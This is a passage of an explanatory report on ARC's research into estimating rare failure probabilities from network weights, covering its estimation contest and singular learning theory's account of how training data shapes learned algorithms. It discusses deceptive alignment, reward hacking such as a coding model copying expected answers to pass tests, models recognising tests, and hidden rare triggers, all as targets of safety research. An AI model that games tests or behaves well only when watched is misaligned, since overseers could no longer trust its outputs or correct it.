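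"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC uses it for estimates that deduce a network's average output from its structure, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. If the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it counts only the outputs already checked. The sampling estimate is almost certainly right here, so the principle can hold only if every such regularity has a reason short enough to write down. ARC believes that every one does, but this is the boldest part of the conjecture.

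As stated, the principle could be satisfied by an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the network's input into a context and the rest. The estimator must predict the average output for a randomly chosen context, using the same explanation for every context. In a more practical version, a second program tracks training and builds the explanation along the way, in roughly the time that training takes. If building the explanation took exactly as long as training, it would double the compute required. ARC considers that well worth it to avoid catastrophe, though a developer racing its competitors may disagree.

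An estimator that only matched sampling wouldn't help with the developer's problem. For a failure rate of one in a million and a budget of 10,000 runs, the permitted error is about one in 100,000, which is ten times the rate itself, so an estimator that always returned zero would meet the standard. ARC's safety case also depends on the expectation that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network, including the most random ones, would do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Nobody has shown this. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, describes the agenda as "an ambitious bet". The agenda has at least given ARC problems to check its work against, and ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits the principle of matching sampling with much of the technical progress since.

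### Following a whole distribution through a network

The main technique so far is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. ARC has developed it for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Cumulant propagation passes a summary of all possible inputs through these layers at once, whereas a normal run passes through a single input.

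The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means of the values in a layer, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and higher are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from one.

1. Start with the input distribution. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the means are 0, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
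2. Apply the weights. If a layer has means μ and covariance matrix Σ, its weighted sums have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights. Higher cumulants follow a similar rule. This step adds no new error.
3. Apply the activation function. Here the procedure has to approximate.
4. Repeat for each layer and read off the mean of the output.

For a single neuron the third step is easy to do by hand. Suppose the weighted sum is Y = m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal number. ReLU keeps Y when it is positive, which happens when Z > −m/s, and otherwise outputs zero. The term m therefore counts with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below a. The term sZ contributes s times the average of Z over the same region, which works out at φ(m/s), the height of the normal curve at that point. So

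E[ReLU(Y)] = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s).

For a standard normal input, m = 0 and s = 1, so the mean output is φ(0) ≈ 0.399. A similar calculation gives a variance of 0.341.

Covariances between neurons need another tool. Hermite polynomials are a standard series (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on) chosen so that the product of any two different ones averages zero for a standard normal z. Any reasonable activation function can be written as a sum of them, and for ReLU

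ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The first term is the mean from the hand calculation. For two neurons whose inputs have correlation ρ, only matching terms contribute to the covariance of their outputs, so the covariance is 0.25ρ + 0.08ρ² + …. In a random network 256 neurons wide, ρ is typically around 1/16, so the ρ² term adds only about 2% and the procedure can drop it. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and the 0.25ρ term alone would give a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341, so the procedure calculates variances separately and exactly. In experiments without this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

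Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives one ReLU output minus another, independent one. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating it as normal gives the next ReLU a mean output of √0.682 × 0.399, or about 0.329, which is 17% above the exact value of 0.282. The difference isn't normal because a quarter of the time both ReLUs output zero. The third cumulant is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313. Adding more inputs reduces the error far more. If the neuron added 128 such outputs and subtracted another 128, the normal approximation would be off by only about 0.04%, since the sum of many independent terms is close to normal.

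### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) reports how well cumulant propagation works on networks with random weights, as all networks have before training. It proves that for a fixed number of layers, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. A network of width n has about n² weights per layer, and sampling needs 1/ε² runs to get a squared error of ε², so it takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², which is less by a factor of n. The proof covers only high accuracies (ε² no larger than about 1/n²) and assumes polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof.

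The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers, widths of up to 256, and random normal inputs. The researchers took the true averages from about 17 billion random runs and repeated everything with five random sets of weights. They compared methods by how much arithmetic each needed to reach a given error. At width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers. On networks with 4, they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient, and more than 100 times in some cases. With 8 hidden layers, they began to become less efficient than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

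The method's squared error seems to grow with depth, roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant, while the error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. When compared by running time on actual hardware instead of by amount of arithmetic, the method stayed ahead with 2 hidden layers but did worse in general, which the researchers attribute mostly to unoptimised code. These problems look easier to fix than the restriction to inputs with a simple formula, since nobody has a formula for the real requests in developers' logs.

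The rare-event test comes closest to what a developer would want. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of an unusual event. Their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs, which give little information about events rarer than 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer, roughly 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability. By the earlier reasoning, sampling would need about 6 million runs to do as well. The method outperformed sampling until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, and beyond that it did hardly better than guessing zero.

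Two of the comparison methods used random runs to measure the distribution of the weighted sum just before the threshold. The one that used only the mean and variance did worse than the one that also used the third cumulant, so the distribution's departure from a normal shape matters in the tail. Cumulant propagation beat both, so it computed the third cumulants from the weights more accurately than random runs could measure them. So far, though, it has only reached event rates of about 1 in 57 million, far from the 10⁻¹² that the wide distribution would require, and only in networks with no catastrophes to find.

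A developer can also calculate how an estimate worked out from the weights would change if each weight moved slightly, and then train the model to lower the estimate directly. Ordinary training might never include a dangerous event that happens once in a billion inputs, in which case it would not teach the model to avoid the event. Training on a good estimate of the event's probability would make the event less likely even if it never occurred during training. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents this as a possible way to avoid deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim.

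In ARC's first training run on estimates from the weights, a student network 8 neurons wide learned to imitate a random teacher 16 neurons wide, both with 4 hidden layers, over 256 steps. It learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on random samples. Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The errors of random samples differ at every step and tend to cancel, whereas an estimate from the weights can be wrong in the same direction each time. Their guarantees also cover only random networks, and the student was no longer random once training began. Another group had already trained small models with a version of the method that tracks only means and covariances. The new work extends it to higher cumulants, which the rare-event test suggests are needed to estimate tail events.

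## The gap between random networks and trained ones

Cumulant propagation, a method ARC published in May 2026, beats sampling on networks with random weights. In these networks, each neuron adds up many unrelated contributions, so the values in a layer are nearly normally distributed and nearly independent, and a few low-order statistics describe them well. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which can create exact relations between neurons that random weights would almost never produce. Low-order statistics can miss these relations completely.

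Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a later neuron fires only when all three output −1. If the three are independent, the later neuron fires on one input in eight. Now suppose training has made the third neuron output the product of the first two. Each neuron still outputs +1 half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, so an estimate that uses only means and covariances is still one in eight. But whenever the first two output −1, the third outputs +1, so the later neuron never fires.

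Third cumulants would detect this relation. But if one neuron is the product of ten others, any ten of the eleven still behave as if they were independent. Only an eleventh-order statistic would detect the relation, and a layer of 256 neurons has more than 10¹⁸ of those. Someone who already knew the relation could state it in one sentence and use it to correct the estimate. ARC calls this kind of hint "advice".

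### Advice from watching training

In 2026, an Alignment Research Center researcher, writing in a personal capacity, described how advice would fit into the plan. A program would monitor training, identify structure as it enters the weights, and convert it into advice for the estimator.

It's unclear what advice should look like, but the researcher's best guess is that it is a form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A network with a strange property always has weights of lower Kolmogorov complexity than random ones. The shortest program may be useless in practice, though. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, but someone with only those would have to repeat the training to learn anything from them. Advice might therefore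 be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Finding advice can also be seen as searching for a different distribution from which the trained weights would be a typical draw, so that methods designed for typical networks work again.

He calls many of these thoughts half-baked. ARC doesn't yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and he says continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag.

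ARC wants to watch training because most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program, including a neural network, so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If training could leave a model's weights similarly scrambled, a developer could reliably estimate the model's behaviour only by recording each structure as training created it.

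If ARC is right, a developer who wants this analysis for a release decision would have to start monitoring before training begins, without knowing whether it will need the results. An outside evaluator who received only the weights couldn't do the analysis. Developers already save checkpoints, but these may be too far apart to show how a structure formed.

### The estimation contest of 2026

ARC's plan is to get good estimates for random networks first, then work out how to adapt them at each step of training. ARC says even the first part is incomplete, because its methods break down as networks get deeper. To speed this up, it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition host AIcrowd. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each final neuron's average output over normally distributed inputs. The budget allows roughly as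 much arithmetic as 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that an entry's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, or by a fixed minimum share if it used less than that. Lower scores are better. Contestants could use any method, including running the network, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

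The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. In these networks doubling the input doubles the output, so only the input's direction matters, and the task is to spread the directions evenly. The popular choice, used in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) and other entries, is 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions. Any two directions from different sets meet at nearly a right angle (about 86 or 94 degrees). Adding the opposite of every direction gives 66,048 inputs. The opposites cancel any part of the output that only flips sign with the input, which is correct because the true average of that part is zero.

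| Phase 1 method | Squared error (×10⁻⁷) | Score (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (the organisers' reference) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Chosen inputs (skye_nygaard's entry) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Chosen inputs plus a correction computed from the weights | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| No runs of the network, best published | 27 | 17 |
| No runs of the network, learned estimator | 150 | 20 |
| Top of the public board, method unpublished | 0.4 | 0.2 |

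Most of these figures come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* by jamesrahenry (2026), a participant who used a language model to digest the other contestants' write-ups. The best published estimator that never runs the network is described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. It extends cumulant propagation and had 77% less error than ARC's third-order version on a panel of 30 networks. Its error on that panel was still 7.94 times that of the chosen inputs, and the gap was wider on the contest's public networks. The learned estimator comes from *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* by Pepper (2026), which lists the AI model Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. According to jamesrahenry, the part Pepper designed the estimator around had almost no effect on its predictions, though it took 61% of the computation.

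The published entries may not represent the field. An earlier version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites one participant who scanned 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. Contestants competing for the score prizes had a reason not to share their methods. The most interesting unknown is the top entry on the public board, whose error is about a fifth of that achieved with the 66,048 chosen inputs. Another participant proved that, for idealised very wide networks, a fixed set of that many inputs with no negative weights can do hardly any better than those. The top entry may therefore adapt its inputs or their weights to each network, which would mean it does use structure in the network.

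The organisers' account is consistent with the main finding. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

The shape changed after a disappointing round, but ARC's theory had already predicted that shape would matter. The error of cumulant propagation depends on the ratio of depth to width, which fell from 1/8 to 1/64. This should cut the third-order method's error by a factor of about 500 (8³). jamesrahenry also tested a grid of shapes and found that a simple estimate from the weights and plain sampling were about equally good at the Phase 1 shape. The depth at which sampling became the better method rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at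 width 1,024.

Estimates computed from the weights did far better in Phase 2. *Everything we tried* reports that by 10 September 504aldo, a one-person team, was tenth of 139 on the public board with a version of cumulant propagation that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling.

ARC's own baseline, which tracks only means and covariances, had a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding the third cumulant reduced this to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and adding an approximation to the fourth that takes little compute halved the remaining error. The leaders had slightly lower errors and used about 15% of the budget, while 504aldo used 25% and didn't know how they did it. A language model wrote the code and a log that the post draws on, but the scores come from the contest's grader. Submissions closed on 17 October. The September order is provisional because a re-run on networks that no contestant has seen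 decides the prizes.

These results support ARC's expectation for random networks that are much wider than they are deep, but it is less clear that they are progress toward handling trained networks. 504aldo's approximation to the fourth cumulant uses one constant per layer, fitted on eight random networks, and it works because random networks of the same shape resemble each other. There is no reason to expect the same constants in a trained model. ARC seems to have anticipated this problem. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside a separate prize for ideas that improve understanding, and state that ARC is less interested in fine-tuned constants and heavy sampling.

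The success of chosen inputs in Phase 1 is also little evidence that they would find rare failures. Well-spread inputs give a good average when the network behaves much the same way everywhere. If a trained model misbehaves only in a narrow region of its input space, 66,048 evenly spread inputs will probably miss that region, just as random inputs would.

### What ARC has for trained networks

ARC has much less to show for trained networks. It calls good estimation from their weights challenging "even for tiny models". Its estimates for the small transformers from the compact proofs depended on a researcher first working out how the networks compute their answer, which is possible for a network that picks the largest of four numbers. ARC also maintains AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained models that researchers have not yet fully explained. AlgZoo is a useful test of the program because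 researchers can measure exactly how each model behaves and check whether an explanation predicts it. If people can't explain models this small by hand, ARC has to hope that an automatic search does better.

The contest also used only multilayer perceptrons, not transformers. Attention is harder to analyze because it multiplies and divides quantities that depend on each other. For a small attention model, ARC (2024) replaced the full distribution of each internal quantity with a short list of representative values and their probabilities. This method needs a special shortcut for the sum in attention's denominator, since adding the terms one at a time would be slow. ARC would like outside academics to extend the newer methods to transformers, among other jobs.

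### Real inputs

In the contest, the inputs follow a known formula, but a developer has only a large sample of real requests. The Alignment Research Center researcher suggests assuming a family of distributions, using the sample to find which member fits, and then calculating the model's average over that member from the weights.

For example, suppose a single input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the developer knows the variance but not the mean. A failure occurs whenever the input exceeds 3, which has a probability of 0.135%. Estimating this probability by counting failures among T samples gives a squared error of about 0.00135/T. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the probability from the formula, gives about 0.00002/T, nearly 70 times smaller. This gain depends on the inputs really being normal, including far from the mean,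 where the failures are. Nobody has a family of distributions they could trust this way for the requests a chatbot receives.

This approach treats unseen inputs as similar to seen ones, which ARC refuses to do for a model's behaviour. The researcher justifies the difference by arguing that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature in that way. A developer can't deduce from theory how many people will ask for homework help, and so has to measure it. The justification seems weaker for attackers, who do search for inputs that break a model. ARC has spent little time on real inputs, but the researcher says that recent work has turned the topic into definite technical questions.

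### A definition of catastrophe

The calculation also needs a precise rule for which outputs count as bad, and ARC's group of language-model judges is only a stand-in. More broadly, the researcher wants a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world. He doubts that any short list of rules could capture morality, so he prefers an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves the hard questions to their future selves. Such an AI could cheat by persuading users that things had gone well, so the scoring function would have to distinguish this from things actually going well. He considers this problem the most neglected part of the agenda and expects ARC won't be able to test its ideas about it for years.

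A narrower definition may be enough for a release decision. A developer could ask how often an agent deletes files outside its assigned folder and check the answer with a simple program. That would miss harms nobody had thought to define, but it would avoid the philosophical problem.

### Good results for the wrong reason

In mechanistic anomaly detection, a developer would first obtain an explanation of why a model does well on its training data. When the model later produced an output that looked good, the developer would check whether the same explanation accounted for it, and flag the output if it didn't. For example, a coding model might normally pass tests because it writes correct programs. If it passed a test by copying the expected answers into its code, the result would look the same, but the explanation would not account for it.

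This part of the program fits the standard case most closely, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gives good outputs for the wrong reason. The researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the intended task). But nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture. He writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and he doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models perform well.

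It is also hard to decide when two mechanisms are different. A model may handle French and English requests through partly separate computations, and a detector that flagged every good answer produced by an unfamiliar mechanism would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

### How likely ARC thinks it is to succeed

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined several obstacles to the agenda in a sequence of posts that ARC introduced to its own readers. In a later account, an ARC researcher replies mainly that the agenda has moved on, since much of what ARC now considers central, including the matching sampling principle, came to prominence after Matolcsi wrote. This reply is fair for random networks, where ARC has since produced algorithms that anyone can test. It is weak for advice and anomaly detection, because the researcher concedes that ARC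 has no worked example of advice and no precise statement of anomaly detection.

In August 2026, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do it for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't answer. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation. He mostly doubts that finding the explanation is nearly as easy as finding the behaviour through training, and he puts the chance of that at less than 50%.

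He also expects that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. This makes the program unusually easy to check on. By the second half of 2027, ARC should either have estimates for small trained networks that beat sampling or a good idea of why it can't get them. Christiano's case for the research is that alignment needs a backup plan, and a 10% chance can justify it on those grounds. But a 10% chance gives a developer no reason to delay decisions about a current model until the result is in.

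### The standard case

If ARC succeeded, a developer could estimate how often its model would cause a catastrophe in real use. The estimate would cover inputs that nobody had tried, so it wouldn't matter that the model could recognise tests. A high estimate would be a warning, and the developer could respond by training the model directly to lower it.

A low estimate could also justify release even if the method were quite fallible. The developer with a 2% prior releases only below 1%. If the estimate comes out low for 90% of safe models and, wrongly, for a third of unsafe ones, a low estimate reduces the probability that the model is unsafe to about 0.75%. But the developer would need to know those error rates, and missing advice could make them much worse. If training had built a rare trigger into the model and the monitoring program had overlooked it, the estimate could come out low for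 the same reason that the three-neuron estimate came out wrong.

The developer can't currently get such an estimate for any model it might release, so heuristic arguments don't change its choice between releasing, restricting, retraining and holding. At most, they could lead a developer that thought ARC might succeed to keep more detailed records of its training runs, which would cost little compared with the runs themselves.

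The property is partly defined. The failure probability is a precise number once someone has fixed the model, the inputs and the catastrophe detector, but nobody has fixed the last two for a real product, and "mechanistic" and "advice" have no formal definitions. Researchers have computed estimates on small networks but not on frontier-size models. The best results are for random networks, and the 2024 test on small language models covered only harmless single-token events. Wu and Hilton and the contest organisers checked estimates against known answers, but neither used models with planted faults. A natural next test would be to plant a trigger in a small trained model, rare enough that sampling would miss it, because the researchers would know its true rate. No estimate exists for a frontier model, so none has changed a real decision.

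## What singular learning theory says about a model and its training data

ARC wants to record structure as training builds it into a network, and singular learning theory uses statistics to study the same process. The theory predicts which of the many parameter settings that fit the training data a learner will end up with, and how this depends on the data. If these predictions held for large models, a developer could choose training data based on the kind of model it would produce and rely less on testing afterwards.

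Watanabe developed the theory for a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. The starting distribution is called the prior, and each training example shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−n·L(w)), where L(w) is its average loss per example. This updated distribution is called the posterior.

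### Why a less accurate solution can win

A solution here means a region of neighbouring settings that handle the task in much the same way, and L is the lowest loss in that region. The solution's share of the posterior depends on how low L is and on how much room there is around the minimum. After n examples, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their probability. Watanabe's theory shows that the volume of settings within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. With ε = 1/n, the volume that still counts is about n^(−λ), so the solution's total probability is proportional to about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

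n·L + λ·log n

Most of the posterior ends up on the solution with the lowest free energy. Free energy is roughly the sum of an error penalty proportional to n, the number of training examples, and a complexity penalty proportional to log n. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more relative to complexity as the data accumulate.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a coefficient of 100, and solution B has a loss of 0.012 and a coefficient of 60. With 100,000 examples, A's free energy is 1,000 + 1,151 = 2,151 and B's is 1,200 + 691 = 1,891, so B has the lower free energy despite its higher loss. With a million examples, A has the lower free energy, at 11,382 compared with 12,829 for B. The two are equal at about 248,000 examples, where n/log n = 40/0.002 = 20,000.

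The switch is abrupt because free energies are logarithms of probabilities. Under the formula, B is about 5 million times as probable as A at 240,000 examples, and A is about a million times as probable as B at 256,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, and these terms can move or remove the switching point.

This matters for safety because two solutions with nearly the same training loss can behave differently on other inputs. If their losses are exactly equal, the theory predicts the simpler solution, the one with the lower λ, whether or not it is the one the developer intended.

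*You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, applies singular learning theory to alignment. Developers align models with largely the same methods they use to make them more capable, and mostly vary the data, such as example conversations, human preferences or written principles. This data specifies what the developer wants only indirectly, so a model can fit it in an unintended way. The researchers propose that patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss, which shapes the stages of learning, which in turn shape the algorithms in the final weights. If someone could work backwards through this chain, they could choose data that would produce an algorithm meeting a given requirement. Supporters of this approach accept that it would not guarantee safety by itself.

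### Measuring the complexity of a trained network

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the local learning coefficient, which applies Watanabe's definition of λ to the neighbourhood of one trained setting w*. If the loss rises like u² when a weight moves by u, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum span a width proportional to the square root of ε, and that weight adds ½ to λ. If the loss rises only like u⁴, the weight adds ¼, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. If the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the pair adds ½ instead of 1.

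In classical statistical models, the data determine every weight, and the learning coefficient λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that many settings of the weights compute the same function, and their coefficients can be much lower. A network would have a coefficient of 100 if the data fully determined 200 independent directions in its weights, however many weights it had.

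Researchers estimate the coefficient from the loss of nearby settings:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

E averages over settings drawn near w* from a softened posterior, where a setting's probability is proportional to e^(−nβL(w)). Each fully pinned-down direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, so multiplying by nβ counts ½ for each. β is set to 1/log n because Watanabe showed that the average total loss of these samples is about n·L(w*) + λ/β, which equals the free energy at that value. For a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so if the nearby settings' loss averages 0.00138 above the trained one's, the estimate is about 100.

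No one can average over every nearby setting, so researchers collect samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This is ordinary training with two additions, a pull back towards w* and random noise. Each step replaces the weights w with

w − (s/2) · [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s · noise

where s is the step size and γ the strength of the pull. The noise pushes the weights away from the trained setting and the gradient pushes them back wherever the loss rises. In flat directions the weights wander without raising the loss, which lowers the estimate.

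### How far to trust the estimates

Exact learning coefficients are known only for simple networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists reduced-rank regression models and deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, among the solved cases. It also gives an upper-bound formula for three-layer networks. Solved cases are useful for checking samplers, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) builds a benchmark from models whose true coefficients can be calculated.

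For language models, there is no true value to check the estimates against, so the support is indirect. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that estimates for Pythia, a family of open language models, correlate closely with how well the models can be compressed, as expected of a measure of complexity. However, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a rival measure of local volume that needs only a few samples.

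The most worrying evidence comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). With the standard pull toward the trained weights, the sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions produced an estimate that reflected only the pull. Ji, Wang and Sun had to define an allowed region explicitly and vary one part of the network at a time.

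According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied the coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. Frontier models are probably much larger. Given the difficulty at 1 billion parameters, running the estimator on a larger model also doesn't show that its estimate is accurate.

### Stages of learning

The free-energy formula predicts that learning proceeds in jumps, from simple solutions with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a case small enough to calculate by hand. A network must represent six inputs in two internal dimensions. It can arrange five of them as a pentagon, with a loss of 0.0687 and a learning coefficient of 7, or all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482 and a learning coefficient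 of 8.5. The hexagon's coefficient is higher because it pins down three more parameters, each adding 0.5. The formula predicts that the hexagon will have the lower free energy once there are more than about 445 training examples.

Hoogland and colleagues then looked for stages of learning in transformers trained in the ordinary way. They found that the estimated coefficient marks such stages in a language model with two layers and 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland, van Wingerden and colleagues, 2024) later refined the coefficient by varying only part of the network, which helps show which attention heads are taking on separate roles.

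*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from reward. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between what an agent earns and the most it could earn, and proves a matching formula. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds when the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy.

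They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese sat in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse typically went through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average coefficient (25 runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
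| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

As predicted, regret fell sharply and the coefficient rose sharply at each phase change. The estimates vary between runs by a fifth to more than a third of the average, but the phases are far enough apart that their order is clear.

A developer who stopped training in phase 2 would have a mouse that has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese, but that looks competent whenever the cheese is in or near the corner. According to the theory, more training fixes this only if the mistake loses enough reward. Suppose the cheese were away from the corner in just one episode in a thousand, and the coefficients stayed the same. The corner-seeking policy would then lose at most 0.001 per episode, and the formula would favour it until the mouse had seen at least about 3 million episodes. An agent that misbehaves only in rare situations is in a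 similar position, because those situations contribute little to its average reward. Elliott and colleagues speculate that seeking resources might also be simpler to represent than many separate strategies for different tasks, and might therefore be favoured even if it earned slightly less.

### Tracing structure back to data

A coefficient says how complex a solution is, but nothing about which data made it so. Susceptibilities connect the two. Researchers choose a quantity φ that depends on the weights, such as how much the loss rises when only one attention head varies. They draw nearby settings with SGLD and, for each one, record φ and the loss ℓ on a single training example. The susceptibility of φ to that example is

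χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where Cov is the covariance across the samples. If the settings that do well on the example also tend to have a high φ, then giving the example more weight in training would raise φ, and χ is positive. The idea comes from physics, where the natural fluctuations of a system reveal how it would respond to a small push. Nobody has to retrain the model to get the answer, as long as the push is small.

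*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the 3-million-parameter language model, which has 16 attention heads. The researchers tabulated susceptibilities for every head across a large number of tokens and looked for the strongest patterns. The second strongest linked the induction circuit to text that repeats something from earlier in the passage. The heads in this circuit find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. The circuit was already well known, which made the pattern easier to recognise. In a larger comparison by Gordon and colleagues, half of the clusters of susceptibilities in one small Pythia model matched sparse autoencoder features from another.

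Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. They start with a desired change in the model's internal quantities, dμ, and solve for the smallest change in the data, dh, that should produce it:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ is the whole table of susceptibilities and χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the closest thing a non-square table has to an inverse. To strengthen or weaken the induction circuit, the solution is to change the weight on the tokens that the table links to it. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each of four weights. Giving those tokens almost no weight prevented induction heads from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made the heads form sooner. Models trained normally usually had one induction head, and those trained with quadrupled weight often had three.

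The other experiment is closer to the safety problem. Transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested, but the training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Two algorithms therefore scored perfectly in training, one that checks the nesting, as intended, and one that only compares the two counts. Tests drawn from the training distribution cannot distinguish them, but models that only count are nearly always wrong on the omitted strings.

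Wang and Murfet measured which training examples raised each algorithm's coefficient, added more strings of those kinds, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data. In the table, a score near 1 on the omitted strings means a model checks the nesting.

| Training data | Average score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
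| Extra strings with almost equal counts | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings raised the complexity of the nesting algorithm without changing that of the counting algorithm, and all 100 models learned to count. This is strong evidence that examples both algorithms label identically can decide which one a network learns. For a developer it is a little discouraging, because the method removed the intended algorithm completely but could install it only part of the time. The almost equal strings were meant to make counting more complex. Instead they lowered the coefficient of both algorithms, and of nesting by much more, so they had the intended effect for a reason Wang and Murfet hadn't predicted. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a formula about small changes.

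### A test on a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried the method on a real fault in a 9-billion-parameter model. Reward models tend to score long and heavily formatted answers too highly, and models trained against them learn to write such answers. RM-Bench, a benchmark for this bias, has an easy part, in which the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one, and a hard part, in which the better answer is the plainer one. A reward model that scores answers on their content should do well on both.

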